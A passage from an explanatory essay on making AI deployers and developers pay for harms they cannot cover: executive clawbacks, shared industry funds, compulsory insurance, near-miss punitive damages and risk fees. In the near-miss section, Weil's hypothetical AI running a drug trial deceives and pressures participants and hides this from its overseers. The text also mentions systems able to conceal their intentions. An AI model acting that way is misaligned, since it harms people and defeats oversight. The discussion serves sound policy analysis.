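Most personal penalties also require proof that the executive did something wrong, which is hard to establish when an AI agent chose the harmful step. Nobody ordered that step, and the firm's logs may show exactly what the agent did but not what the executive knew. If a court could establish fault in only one accident in ten, the $15 million fine would deter the executive only as much as a $1.5 million fine imposed after every accident. The executive would then spend only $23.6 million on care, and the risk would be about 3%.

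Lawmakers could make fault easier to prove by giving executives specific duties, such as approving the list of systems that agents may enter or testing the emergency shutdown every month. A court could then check whether executives had performed these duties, and wouldn't have to work out why an agent misbehaved. But executives might do only what the duties require, and new kinds of agents may be dangerous in ways that the duties don't cover.

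A clawback, which takes back pay after something goes wrong, can apply without proof of fault if the executive's contract allows it. Suppose the law made the example firm hold back $10 million of the chief executive's pay and cancel it after any serious accident. The executive would have $15 million at stake, including the shares, and would spend $40.3 million on care. The risk would be about 1.3%, much lower than with a larger fine that courts could rarely impose.

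*Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests* suggests that bankers should owe money personally if their firm fails. They could accept this liability by signing an agreement like a partnership's or by holding *assessable stock*, shares whose owners may have to pay in more money later. Either would put some of an executive's existing wealth at risk, as well as future pay.

### Making rival developers share the bill

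Friedman would make the other leading AI developers pay what a bankrupt one can't. The proposal is based on the state funds that use other insurers' money to pay an insolvent insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might use its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

If the scheme covered the example firm, its owners would still lose $500 million in the accident, so they would have no new reason to be careful. Any new pressure to take care would have to come from the other members. A large developer responsible for a fifth of the $9.5 billion shortfall would owe $1.9 billion. Cutting the accident risk from 4% to 0.2% would save that developer about $72 million on average. The extra care would cost $59.9 million, so the developer would gain even if it paid for all of it.

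A developer responsible for a twentieth of the bill would save only $18 million, and would rather let someone else pay. The scheme therefore works best with a few large members, or with members who can agree on a common policy. Friedman expects members to negotiate safety standards and outside audits, and to share tools that make AI systems easier to control. Developers now have little reason to share such tools, which are expensive to create and easy to copy.

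The plan can work only if members can see how a rival runs its agents and can make it change. A developer that rents its model to the example firm can do both, since it can monitor use and cut off access. It would have much less power over another large developer that was racing to beat it.

*Moral hazard*, the temptation to take less care when others will pay, depends on when the rivals start paying. Under Friedman's simplest rule, they pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has. If they instead paid for all damage above $200 million, the example firm's owners could lose at most $200 million. The owners would then spend nothing on care, and the accident risk would rise to 10%.

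Friedman nevertheless sees a case for earlier help if a firm's collapse would interrupt important safety work or send its staff and technology to a less careful competitor. The firm could then receive the money as a loan to be repaid over time, so its owners would bear more of the cost.

The formula may need more work than the trigger. Computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size, not how carefully it supervises its agents. A developer that doubled its spending on monitoring would owe the same as before, while one that shrank would owe less. It is also unclear who would belong, and Friedman lists membership among the design questions in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. A scheme for companies that develop the most advanced models might leave out a firm like the example firm, which rents its model but could still do great damage with it.

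Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may also break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive in court, where judges weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but Friedman would still write an exemption into the law to remove any doubt. The exemption would need limits, because large developers could set standards that mainly kept new competitors out.

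The members might also be least able to pay when victims most needed them to, because an accident bad enough to bankrupt one developer could frighten customers away from the others and reduce their value.

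## Requiring assets or insurance in advance

Under extended liability, victims have to find someone who can pay after the accident. A *financial responsibility requirement* makes the firm show, before it may operate, that it has assets, a bond or insurance to pay for the harm it might do. Many governments impose such requirements on drivers, builders and carriers of hazardous waste. Shavell (2005) works out when these rules reduce harm and whether the law should require assets or insurance.

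### Requiring a minimum amount of assets

Suppose the law required any firm running agents that could do $10 billion of harm to hold at least $2 billion in assets. If the example firm has a rich parent company, the parent might add the missing $1.5 billion. The owners would then have $2 billion at stake, spend $46.1 million on care, and cut the accident risk from 4% to 1%.

If nobody adds the money, the firm has to close. In Shavell's main model nobody can add money, so an asset rule makes no individual firm more careful and raises the average level of care only by excluding the poorest firms, which take the least care. In the model, some minimum is worth having if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the average harm it would do with no care. For firms like the example firm, that harm is $1 billion (10% of $10 billion), and few small AI businesses are worth that much.

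However, the rule also stops firms that could easily pay for the harm they would do on average. With efficient care, the example firm's expected harm is $20 million, and its assets are 25 times that amount. Closing the firm would prevent a careless $200 million project, but it would also give up the gain of about $102 million from the same project run with efficient care.

For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum is always below the full harm. Owners with $9.9 billion at stake already behave almost exactly as they should, so excluding them would prevent very little harm and lose the value of their businesses. If owners can raise more money at a moderate cost, the best minimum is higher, because fewer good firms have to close.

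An asset rule is also easy to evade if officials check only once. A firm could hold $2 billion on the day of the inspection, then borrow against it and pay out the cash. The rule has to apply continuously to the firm's assets minus its debts.

### Making insurance compulsory

A firm with little money can promise victims a large sum by buying insurance, because the premium it pays in advance is only the average loss. Shavell illustrates this with an activity that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. Some people would gain 5 from it and others 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who gain 15 should take part.

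A minimum-asset rule must require 50 to deter people who would gain only 5, because anyone with less than 50 expects to lose less than 5. But this requirement also excludes people who would gain 15 and own only 30. If the law instead requires insurance for the full harm of 100, the premium is 10. Anyone with 10 can afford it, and only those who would gain 15 will want to buy it.

Compulsory insurance can also make firms more careful, if the insurer can observe their precautions. The example firm's owners wouldn't choose to insure the whole $10 billion. But if the law required them to, and the insurer based the premium on the firm's precautions, they would spend the efficient $78.2 million on care. The risk would fall to 0.2%, and the fair premium would be $20 million.

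If the insurer can't observe how much care the firm takes, it has to charge the same premium whatever the firm does. The owners would lose nothing in an accident, so they would spend nothing on care, and the risk of an accident would be 10%. An insurer that foresaw this would charge $1 billion, twice what the firm owns, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

A smaller requirement is more affordable. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of insurance on top of the $500 million the owners could lose. If the insurer observes the firm's level of care, the firm bears $2.5 billion of the harm, partly through its premium and partly through its owners' potential loss. It spends $50.5 million on care, and the risk is 0.8%.

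If the insurer can't observe care, the same policy makes an accident more likely. An accident would still ruin the owners, but after paying the fair premium of $100 million, they have only $400 million left to lose. They therefore spend $13.9 million on care, and the risk of an accident rises from 4% to 5%.

| Rule for the example firm | Premium | Care | Accident risk | Victims could collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
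| No requirement | none | $18.3 million | 4% | $500 million |
| $2 billion of assets, if the owners can add them | none | $46.1 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| $2 billion of cover, care observed | $16 million | $50.5 million | 0.8% | $2.5 billion |
| $2 billion of cover, care not observed | $100 million | $13.9 million | 5% | $2.4 billion |
| $10 billion of cover, care observed | $20 million | $78.2 million | 0.2% | $10 billion |
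| $10 billion of cover, care not observed | $1 billion | the firm closes | none | nothing to collect |

The $2 billion policy that weakens care still has two benefits. Victims would collect almost five times as much, and the owners' average cost of running the agents would rise from $38.3 million to $133.9 million, so they would drop the $60 million project that wasn't worth its risk.

Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement when insurers observe how much care the insured takes, but either can be better when they don't. The case for requiring full insurance cover is stronger for firms than for individuals, because a firm can borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium.

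The analysis assumes that the victims are strangers. Shavell thinks these requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm endangers only its own customers, who can take the risk into account before they buy. That argument is weak where customers can't judge the product. Amir and colleagues make this point about people who rely on AI legal advice because they can't afford a lawyer. They propose insurance whose premiums depend on the service's measured performance.

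### What Texas drillers did when they needed bonds

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy coverage for environmental damage they might be unable to pay for. They usually bought a bond, which is an outside company's promise to pay the state if the producer doesn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price depended on the producer's finances and safety record, so the sellers could observe at least some of the care that producers took.

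Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using its staggered introduction in Texas. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them. So in any month of the rollout, some firms already needed a bond and similar firms did not yet, while all faced the same oil price.

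Most of these firms were small. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* covers 8,235 producers, of which four-fifths had less than about $1 million in yearly revenue and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000. The table shows what changed, using years that run from March to February.

| Outcome in Texas | Before the rule | After the rule began |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 16.5% in 2001 | 28.3% in 2002, then 8.4% in 2003 |
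| Largest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 7.0% in 2001 | 7.1% in 2002, then 4.3% in 2003 |
| Wells abandoned per lease by departing firms | about 0.08 | about 0.025 |
| Wells that departing firms abandoned each month | about 16 | about 3 |

Oil and gas output at the smaller firms fell by about 5% when they became bonded, but showed no clear change at licence renewals in the three years before or after. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones.

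These results fit the judgment-proof theory well, because the firms that changed were the ones that could previously have escaped their liabilities through bankruptcy. But violations fell partly because the drillers with the worst environmental records left, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better records. Greater care also reduced the damage, and the averages don't show how much of the reduction came from each.

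Boomhower found that the production lost under the rule was mostly expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth, which eases the worry that the rule also closed firms that should have stayed open. Whether the lost production was worth its cost depends partly on how one values the environmental damage.

The bonds were also too small. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), they covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs for abandoned wells in 2015. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that by May 2025, nearly 8,900 inactive wells had no established owner because the company was bankrupt or gone. A requirement that regulators never update will probably be inadequate years later.

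Firms can also transfer the hazard to a poorer firm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American wells with little revenue left are especially likely to be transferred to firms with less revenue, and that transferred wells are less likely to be plugged. A requirement for AI agents should therefore apply separately to each company that runs them. If the example firm split into ten companies, any of which could cause the $10 billion accident, each would need its own $2 billion policy.

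### Fuel tanks and the value of a well-informed insurer

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks that can leak into the water supply. Since 1988 the federal government has required the tanks' owners to show that they can pay for leaks. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* describes the two main options, which are private insurance of at least $1 million per leak and membership of a state programme with comparable cover.

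*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that insurance reduced toxic releases. According to R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*, the study compared states such as Michigan, which required private insurance, with states such as Indiana and Illinois, which ran their own programmes.

Yin and colleagues argue that fines fail because small firms go bankrupt, and safety rules fail because regulators can't inspect every site. Checking that a firm has an insurance policy is much easier than checking that it follows every safety rule.

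In a companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White used fourteen years of data on individual sites and found that leaks fell by more than 20% when a state ended its own programme and owners switched to private insurers. In one state, that meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million, or roughly $130,000 per leak.

Money was available for clean-ups under both systems, so the improvement can't have come only from someone being able to pay. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. This is good evidence for the observed-care case in Shavell's model. But an insurer can learn a lot about a tank from its age, its construction and the records of thousands of earlier leaks. An insurer would find it much harder to observe how attentively someone reviews an AI agent's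 work.

### How American reactor owners share the cost of an accident

No single insurer would cover the worst reactor accident, so the United States combines private insurance with a promise from every reactor owner to help pay. Congress set up the system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has extended it to 2065.

The money comes in layers:

1. **Private insurance.** Each reactor site has had to carry $500 million of cover since 2024.
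2. **Shared payments.** If the damage is greater, the owners of all American reactors divide the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion. The owners pay it only after an accident.
3. **A legal limit.** Above these two layers the owners' liability stops. Congress has promised to consider what more to do for the victims.

If a reactor accident did $10 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor operators would split the other $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. The victims would recover all of their losses, whereas the example firm's victims recover 5%.

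The shared payments do less to encourage care. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $100 million per reactor as the owner of a carefully run one. A careless owner also loses an expensive plant, and the other owners have a reason to monitor that owner, but owners who did nothing wrong pay most of the bill.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes a July 2026 report in which insurers, brokers and researchers, some of them at Anthropic and OpenAI, sketch a layered scheme for covering AI losses. The first layer would be about $500 million of private money, and the second would be an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A government layer could cover losses above the pool.

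CSIS also explains why the nuclear model is hard to copy. Roughly a hundred reactors operate at known sites under one federal regulator, and an accident at one damages one area. A fault in an AI model could harm customers of thousands of unrelated businesses at once. It might be hard to establish that those losses were a single accident, and the law would have to specify in advance who decides.

A pool of five AI developers would also spread a loss much less widely than the owners of 95 reactors do. If the five shared the $9.5 billion equally, each would owe $1.9 billion, which the largest could pay.

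### Insurers are excluding AI

A law that requires AI insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell that insurance. Many ordinary business policies still cover AI by default, because insurers wrote them before AI agents were common and didn't mention AI. But CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI, and that regulators have approved over 80% of the requests.

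The exclusions can be very broad. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the victim's lawyer could void the cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 generative AI exclusions in force by August. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were still spreading and that most businesses had not checked their policies.

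Insurers don't always use the exclusions they have had approved, so an assessor has to read the firm's own policy. AIG, for example, has permission to exclude AI but told regulators it had no current plans to do so. According to CSIS, cover for physical injury and property damage is also still available in general liability and product policies, at least for now.

Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only up to $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. A $50 million policy would pay for 0.5% of the harm from the example firm's accident. Even if the insurer could observe the firm's care perfectly, the policy would raise the firm's spending on care only from $18.3 million to $20.2 million, and the risk of an accident would fall from 4% to 3.6%.

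Large developers face similar limits. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic paid a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a share sale, warns that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident.

CSIS gives two main reasons for the shortage. First, the losses may all arrive together. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses because they rarely burn down on the same day, but 10,000 businesses that run copies of the same AI model could all make the same mistake at once.

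The other reason is that insurers know little about how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, insurers often couldn't say whether a customer used AI. Most AI insurance today is therefore close to Shavell's case in which insurers can't observe how much care a customer takes, and compulsory cover can make accidents more likely. Requiring more insurance before insurers can see how their customers use AI would be a mistake.

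The shortage of AI insurance may not last. CSIS cites the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted because a market will grow, as it did for insurance against cyberattacks. CSIS wants governments to license independent bodies that check companies' AI systems, so that insurers can rely on the results. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this proposal, sponsored the research. The proposal would address the right problem, but nobody yet knows whether such checks would predict accidents.

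### Insuring with a company the firm owns

Companies that can't buy enough insurance sometimes set up a *captive*, an insurer they own. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have considered one, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some online risks.

A captive insurer does little to solve the judgment-proof problem. If the example firm moved $200 million into one, its owners would still have $500 million at stake and spend $18.3 million on care. Victims might benefit if the law reserved the captive's money for them, ahead of lenders. The captive could also buy cover from other insurers, which would bring in outside money. If the captive keeps all the risk, though, no outsider has a reason to inspect the agents or to charge more when the firm is careless.

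A captive insurer is owned by the firm it insures, so a law that accepted captives as insurance would let a firm comply without changing anything. The law should instead count a captive's money as the firm's own assets.

### Trout's mandate for the largest developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes compulsory insurance for a few leading AI developers. The insurance would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and a captive insurer that kept all the risk wouldn't meet the requirement. One specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by the firms it insures. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate, although the proposal might create a powerful competitor.

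The extra money this plan would put at stake is not a strong argument for it. Even if a mutual could offer $20 billion of cover, that would add only about 1% for a developer whose owners already have $1.8 trillion to lose.

For smaller harms, insurance could make a rich developer less careful. Suppose its owners could pay for a $10 billion accident in full, and therefore spend $78.2 million on care. If an insurer that couldn't observe their care covered $8 billion of the loss, the owners would have only $2 billion at stake and would cut their spending to $46.1 million. The accident risk would rise from 0.2% to 1%. This is a reason to leave routine risks out of the mandate, as Trout proposes.

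The plan's value has to come from what the insurer does. Trout lists ways insurers have reduced accidents in other industries, including inspections, safety research, and refusing to cover firms that ignore good practice. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe might correct a founder's optimism or a decision managers made under competitive pressure. It could also slow every member at once, which no developer can do alone.

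Trout thinks requiring insurance works best under strict liability, where the developer is liable without proof of fault. An insurer then can't avoid paying by helping its customer look careful, through paperwork or by keeping damaging facts hidden, as it can under a negligence rule.

### What went wrong with cyber insurance

The main evidence against relying on insurers comes from insurance against cyberattacks. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied its record for lessons about AI. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed to offer low prices and broad cover, and did little to make customers more secure. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance more attacks.

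This happened over roughly twenty years, while cyber insurance in the United States grew to several billion dollars in annual premiums. A large insurance market is therefore not proof that insurers are preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make firms report AI incidents in a standard form, because they don't expect insurers to gather that information themselves.

A single mutual insurer would avoid part of this failure, since no rival insurer could win its customers by asking fewer questions. But the developers would own it and vote on their own rules. They may all prefer lenient ones, particularly if they expect the public to pay for the worst accidents. Developers would also have to show the insurer how their newest models behave, and they might not trust a company that their competitors partly control.

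Insurance had opposite results for fuel tanks and cyberattacks, and AI agents probably fall somewhere between the two. Agents are easier to inspect than most computer networks because their actions leave detailed records. But agents and their faults change within months, so past accidents are less useful for predicting future ones than they are with tanks. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts are a good reason to add independent inspectors to the mutual and keep government safety rules alongside it, but not a strong enough reason to reject Trout's plan outright.

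### Different rules for small deployers and large developers

For a small company that runs someone else's model, compulsory insurance is usually better than an asset requirement. Such a company might have $5 million but be able to cause $50 million of harm. It could never meet a $50 million asset requirement, but it might well be able to afford the insurance premium. Specialist insurers already offer that much cover, and some of them also check what they insure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires certification and quarterly outside tests, and Munich Re pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. If no insurer can observe how careful a company is, a modest asset requirement is safer.

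The example firm is a harder case, because nobody sells the $2 billion policy that would bring its accident risk down to 0.8%. If the law required one today, the firm would have to close. That may be the right result for now, because without insurance its agents cost society about $418 million in care and expected harm, and only a very valuable project would justify running them.

Fuel tank rules let owners use a guarantee from another company or a financial test in place of insurance (EPA, 2014). Similarly, a large developer that supplies the example firm's model could guarantee $2 billion of the firm's liabilities, monitor the firm's agents, and charge more or cut off access if the firm was careless. But CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms currently limit what it owes a business customer to the fees from the previous twelve months, and that its competitors offer comparable terms.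 Under those terms, a customer that had paid $2 million in that period could recover at most that amount from OpenAI, whatever the customer owed to its own victims.

Large developers could meet a requirement to cover harms of a few billion dollars by showing that they have the money and that no one else has a claim on it. Forcing them to insure against those harms would add little for victims and might weaken the owners' incentive to prevent harm. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for catastrophes that developers couldn't pay for themselves, and then mainly if the insurer has enough access and independence to make them change how they work.

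## Pricing harms too large for anyone to pay

Damages and insurance work only if someone can pay after the accident and a court can order them to. A catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage would far exceed what insurers cover, and a worse one might leave no working courts. For harms like these, the law has to act before the accident. It can charge a developer for taking the risk or require specific precautions.

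### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award *punitive damages* when a small accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. These damages, which go beyond the victims' own losses, would cover the catastrophe that might have happened.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the participants, awarding each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

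That $2 billion is the right amount only if the system was certain to cause a small accident of this kind. If the chance was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk that cost society $2 billion.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that can correct for this:

extra damages = N × (victim's loss ÷ expected payable harm) × relative elasticity

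N is the expected harm from catastrophes for which no court could collect damages. The expected payable harm is the average damage from accidents the developer could pay for.

Suppose that releasing a system has a 10% chance of causing an accident whose damages the developer can pay, and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. Because the payable accident has only a one in ten chance of happening, the court should add ten times that amount, or $10 billion, to the damages if it does. Before release, the developer then faces an expected extra payment of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

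Weil suggests courts could use the harm a system has actually done as an estimate of the expected payable harm. In this example, that shortcut would reduce the award to $1 billion and the developer's expected payment to $100 million, a tenth of what it should be.

The elasticity term puts more of the charge on accidents closely related to the catastrophe. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the harm from an accident also halve the catastrophe risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. Suppose half the payable accidents involve deception, with an elasticity of 1, and the other half are equally costly billing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The court would add about $16.7 billion for each accident involving deception and $3.3 billion for each billing error. The average is still $10 billion, but the developer has more reason to prevent deception.

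Economists had already proposed a similar calculation for injurers who often escape being caught. An injurer caught only one time in ten should pay ten times the harm when caught. Weil applies the idea to judgment-proof defendants, replacing rare damages that nobody could pay with smaller damages charged more often.

### The cap returns for small firms

Anthropic, with $122 billion in cash in October 2026, could pay a $10 billion award, but the example firm could not. If the firm took the same risk and caused an accident with $10 million of damage, which it could pay for, its owners would still lose their whole $500 million.

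The near-miss award does increase the owners' expected loss. With ordinary damages alone, they would expect to lose only $500,000 from the catastrophe (0.1% of $500 million). The award adds about $49 million, but the total is still only about 5% of the $1 billion of expected harm.

The award also gives the owners the wrong incentive. If the firm halved the catastrophe risk, the award would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the owners would still lose everything. If it halved the chance of the small accident, they would save about $25 million. So they would try to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits and ignore the catastrophe risk.

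Weil worries that companies will suppress small accidents without becoming safer, and the formula is meant to stop them. If a developer cuts the chance of a payable accident from 10% to 5% but doesn't reduce the catastrophe risk, the award for each accident doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, so its expected payment stays at $1 billion. But this works only if the developer can pay $20 billion. If it has only $12 billion at stake, its expected payment falls to $600 million.

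### Catastrophes that give no warning

A near-miss charge can't work if near misses are too rare. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can charge for catastrophic harm up to 1,000 times the largest award a developer can pay. With only ten, the limit is ten times that award. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion. If that were also the most a developer could pay, near-miss awards could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only a $100 billion one at ten.

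Weil replies that the accidents don't have to happen, as long as developers expect they might. A developer that expects a $10 billion award could prevent the accident and never pay the award. Weil also thinks dangerous systems may reveal themselves because they pursue narrow goals or try something ambitious and fail.

The OpenAI incidents of 2026 give this some support, but they involved systems that people caught, so we can't infer much from them about how often a system able to hide its intentions would cause a small accident first. Weil accepts that liability works badly if such warnings are unlikely, and in that case would consider requiring government approval before release, as with new medicines.

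Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that liability has other gaps, because developers could move to countries with weaker laws and governments running AI systems would often be immune from lawsuits. Treaties could help courts collect damages from foreign developers, but government officials respond more to politics than to damages.

### Can a jury price a 0.1% risk?

To calculate the $10 billion award, a jury has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil wants the jury to base its estimate on what a reasonable developer would have believed when releasing the system. The small accident can suggest which dangers to examine, but the jury shouldn't raise its estimate of the original risk just because that accident occurred.

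Tests of the model could help estimate the probability that it will cause a particular disaster. One set would estimate the probability that the model is capable of causing the disaster, and another the probability that it would do so if it could. If these were 2% and 5%, the probability of the disaster would be 0.1%. If each estimate were about three times too high, the combined estimate would be nearly ten times too high.

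Weil argues that juries don't need to be precise, because developers respond to the average award they expect and mistakes in both directions cancel out. This is true for a developer that can pay every award. But suppose a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, and the owners have $12 billion to lose. The average award is $10 billion, but the owners expect to lose only $6.5 billion. Random errors therefore weaken the owners' incentive to prevent harm, even when juries aren't biased.

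Weil also points out that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This is a good answer to someone who prefers a different way of pricing the risk, but a weaker one to someone who favours cheap precautions that would be worthwhile on almost any estimate.

The economist Robin Hanson earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which damages would rise with each item that applied from a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. This would leave juries less discretion, but Weil thinks that it is arbitrary and that many of the items don't have yes-or-no answers.

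American law would have to change as well. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the victims' losses. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil doubts that judges will make these changes and would prefer that legislatures do it, which would also let developers know the rule in advance.

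In 2024, Cristian Trout, whose later plan for a mutual insurer appears above, also objected that a developer facing such uncertain lawsuits might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

### A government fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to buy disaster insurance from the government. An agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and surveyed experts would estimate its probability. For a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion.

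The developer pays this fee whether or not a near miss happens, and it needs only enough money to cover the expected harm. The cap still matters because it now limits which risks a developer can take. A developer with $500 million couldn't take a risk with an expected harm of $1 billion.

The example firm rents its model, so it wouldn't pay the fee directly. The model's developer might pass on some of the cost, but the firm would pay the same price however well it supervised its agents. A separate charge or rule would have to cover the risks the firm adds.

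Weil is sceptical of a tax on AI risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can pose very different dangers. A fee based only on computing power would encourage smaller models rather than safer ones. Trout describes this problem in the government's old cover for nuclear plants, which charged by maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully.

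Trout's plan could repeat the mistake, because the sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. For the fee to reward a careful developer, the survey would have to ask about that developer's own models and precautions. This matters even more if the government cover protects the developer's assets in a disaster, because the owners would then have less to lose and most of their incentive to take care would have to come from the fee.

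### Paying experts to be honest

Developers know a lot about their models, but understating the risk would lower their fee. Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a survey method Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It pays experts for honest answers even when nobody can check the answers.

Each expert answers a question and predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose the question is whether a disaster has at least a 0.1% chance of happening. The experts typically predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Experts who said yes earn a bonus because their answer is 1.6 times as common as predicted, while those who said no score badly because theirs is 0.8 times as common. Experts also earn more for accurate predictions.

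Respondents do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has found reasons to worry will expect some colleagues to have found them too, so they will expect more people to say yes than the average respondent predicts. The honest answer therefore looks like the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

But this works only if each expert believes that most of the others will be honest, and developers might collude to give low estimates. Trout would therefore make sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine anyone who colludes, and reward whistleblowers. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee. The developer would then have no reason to lie about its own risk, but it would still have a reason to exaggerate its competitors' risks, since that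 would raise their fees.

A larger problem is that honest experts can be wrong. If they all rely on the same mistaken research, the method will pay them for reporting it faithfully. Insurers improve their estimates by comparing them with past accidents, but there is no record of trillion-dollar AI disasters. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The word "insurance" is also misleading for the worst cases. As Trout notes, governments too are judgment-proof against human extinction, so the fee would then be only a tax on risk.

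Trout would spend the money on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their competitors can use the results. The government would add more to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, called quadratic funding, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. Developers could cheat by funding one another's projects, so this part of the plan also needs protection against collusion.

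### Why Shavell favours rules when injurers can't pay

A safety rule avoids the need to put a price on the harm. For example, the government could block the release of any model whose developer hasn't tested an emergency shutdown. The threat of closure deters poor firms as well as rich ones.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability and regulation on knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative costs. Liability has the advantage when firms understand their risks better than officials do, and regulation does when firms couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued. Both cases apply to AI developers, who know far more about their models than the government does but could cause more harm than they can pay for.

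Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation leads to the right amount of care by itself, and that it is generally better to use both. To see why, suppose officials can't tell which firms could do $10 billion of harm and which could do only $1 billion. Under the example firm's formula, the efficient spending on care is $78.2 million for each of the more dangerous firms and $32.2 million for each of the others.

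If the rule requires every firm to spend $32.2 million, the less dangerous firms don't waste money. A dangerous firm with the full $10 billion at stake will still spend $78.2 million because of strict liability. The example firm will spend only the required $32.2 million, but that still cuts its accident risk from 4% to 2%.

### What a safety rule leaves unpriced

Suppose officials know that the example firm is dangerous and require the full $78.2 million of care. The accident risk falls to 0.2%, which still leaves $20 million of expected harm. The owners bear only $1 million of that, so they will run any project worth more than $79.2 million to them, even though the project costs society $98.2 million.

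That $19 million gap is small compared with the $380 million gap when the firm chooses its own level of care. But it applies to every project, and a firm that follows the rule has no reason to count it when deciding how many agents to run.

Rules also leave out precautions that nobody has discovered yet. Weil argues that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but bad at making them look for better ones. Since nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, Weil wants developers to remain liable for harm even if they follow every rule. Legislators would have to make this explicit in a safety law, because courts sometimes decide that regulation replaces liability.

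### How liability can discourage safety testing

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability has a different weakness, which is that it can stop developers from finding out how dangerous their models are.

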